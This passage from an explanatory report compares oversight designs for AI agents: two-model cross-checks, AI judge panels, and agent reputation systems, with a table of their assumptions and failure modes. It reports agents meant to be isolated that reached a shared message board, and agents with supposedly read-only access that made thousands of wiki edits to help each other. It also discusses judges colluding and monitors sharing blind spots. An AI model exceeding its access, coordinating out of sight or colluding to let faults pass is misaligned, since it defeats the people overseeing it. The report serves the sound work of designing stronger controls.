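The provers must also actually be unable to communicate. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that ended up on a shared message board. Tan and colleagues describe another case, in which agents with supposedly read-only internet access made about 17,000 edits to a public wiki in May and June 2026, partly to help each other with their tasks.

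A modest version of the method could still be useful. The company could ask one reviewer how much the customer receives if the payment provider responds late, and ask the other how much leaves the company's account, instead of asking both whether the refund code is sound. The two amounts should match. Even a reviewer that would approve the change regardless would have to give a figure, which an engineer could check by running the code.

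The witnesses should run different models. Two honest copies with the same blind spot would probably give the same wrong figure, and their agreement would look like confirmation. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that other models rarely share the errors a model repeats every time, and its method of detecting those errors improved substantially when it used a second model.

### Three designs compared

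Reputation systems among agents with different owners can fail in the same way, and with less warning, because nobody keeps a register of which agent runs which model. The payment system of Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumes that every account in its starting set is honest. If agents running one model held all those accounts, a single flaw could make the assumption false for all of them at once. (This is an inference, since they don't discuss shared models.)

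Evidence attached to ratings doesn't solve the problem unless somebody checks it. On the Base blockchain, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the feedback with a declared proof of payment and the same share of the feedback with no evidence. They recommend that the registry check whether the rated agent received the payment before the reviewer left the feedback. An agent's owner can't impose such a rule alone. More generally, Reid and colleagues say that an organisation has less power over the controls as its agents deal with more outsiders.

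| Design | What it assumes | What breaks it | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy monitors another | The monitor notices faults that the writer missed, and reports them | A blind spot that both share, or a shared disposition to let certain faults through | A strong monitor running a different model, a weaker trusted model that can also block changes, software tests, and human checks of every critical change |
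| A panel of AI judges votes | The judges err separately, and too few collude to decide the vote | Copies or similar models on the panel, judges that see each other's verdicts, or a writer that can choose its judges | Models with different measured errors, random assignment across those models, verdicts recorded separately, and random checks of unanimous approvals |
| Agents rate or certify each other | Honest trust is costly to win, the seed is honest, and few honest agents vouch for bad ones | Cheap accounts and ratings, or many vouchers that run the same flawed model | A varied trusted seed, a limited budget for each voucher, checked payments, and limits on the combined weight of agents with the same owner or model |
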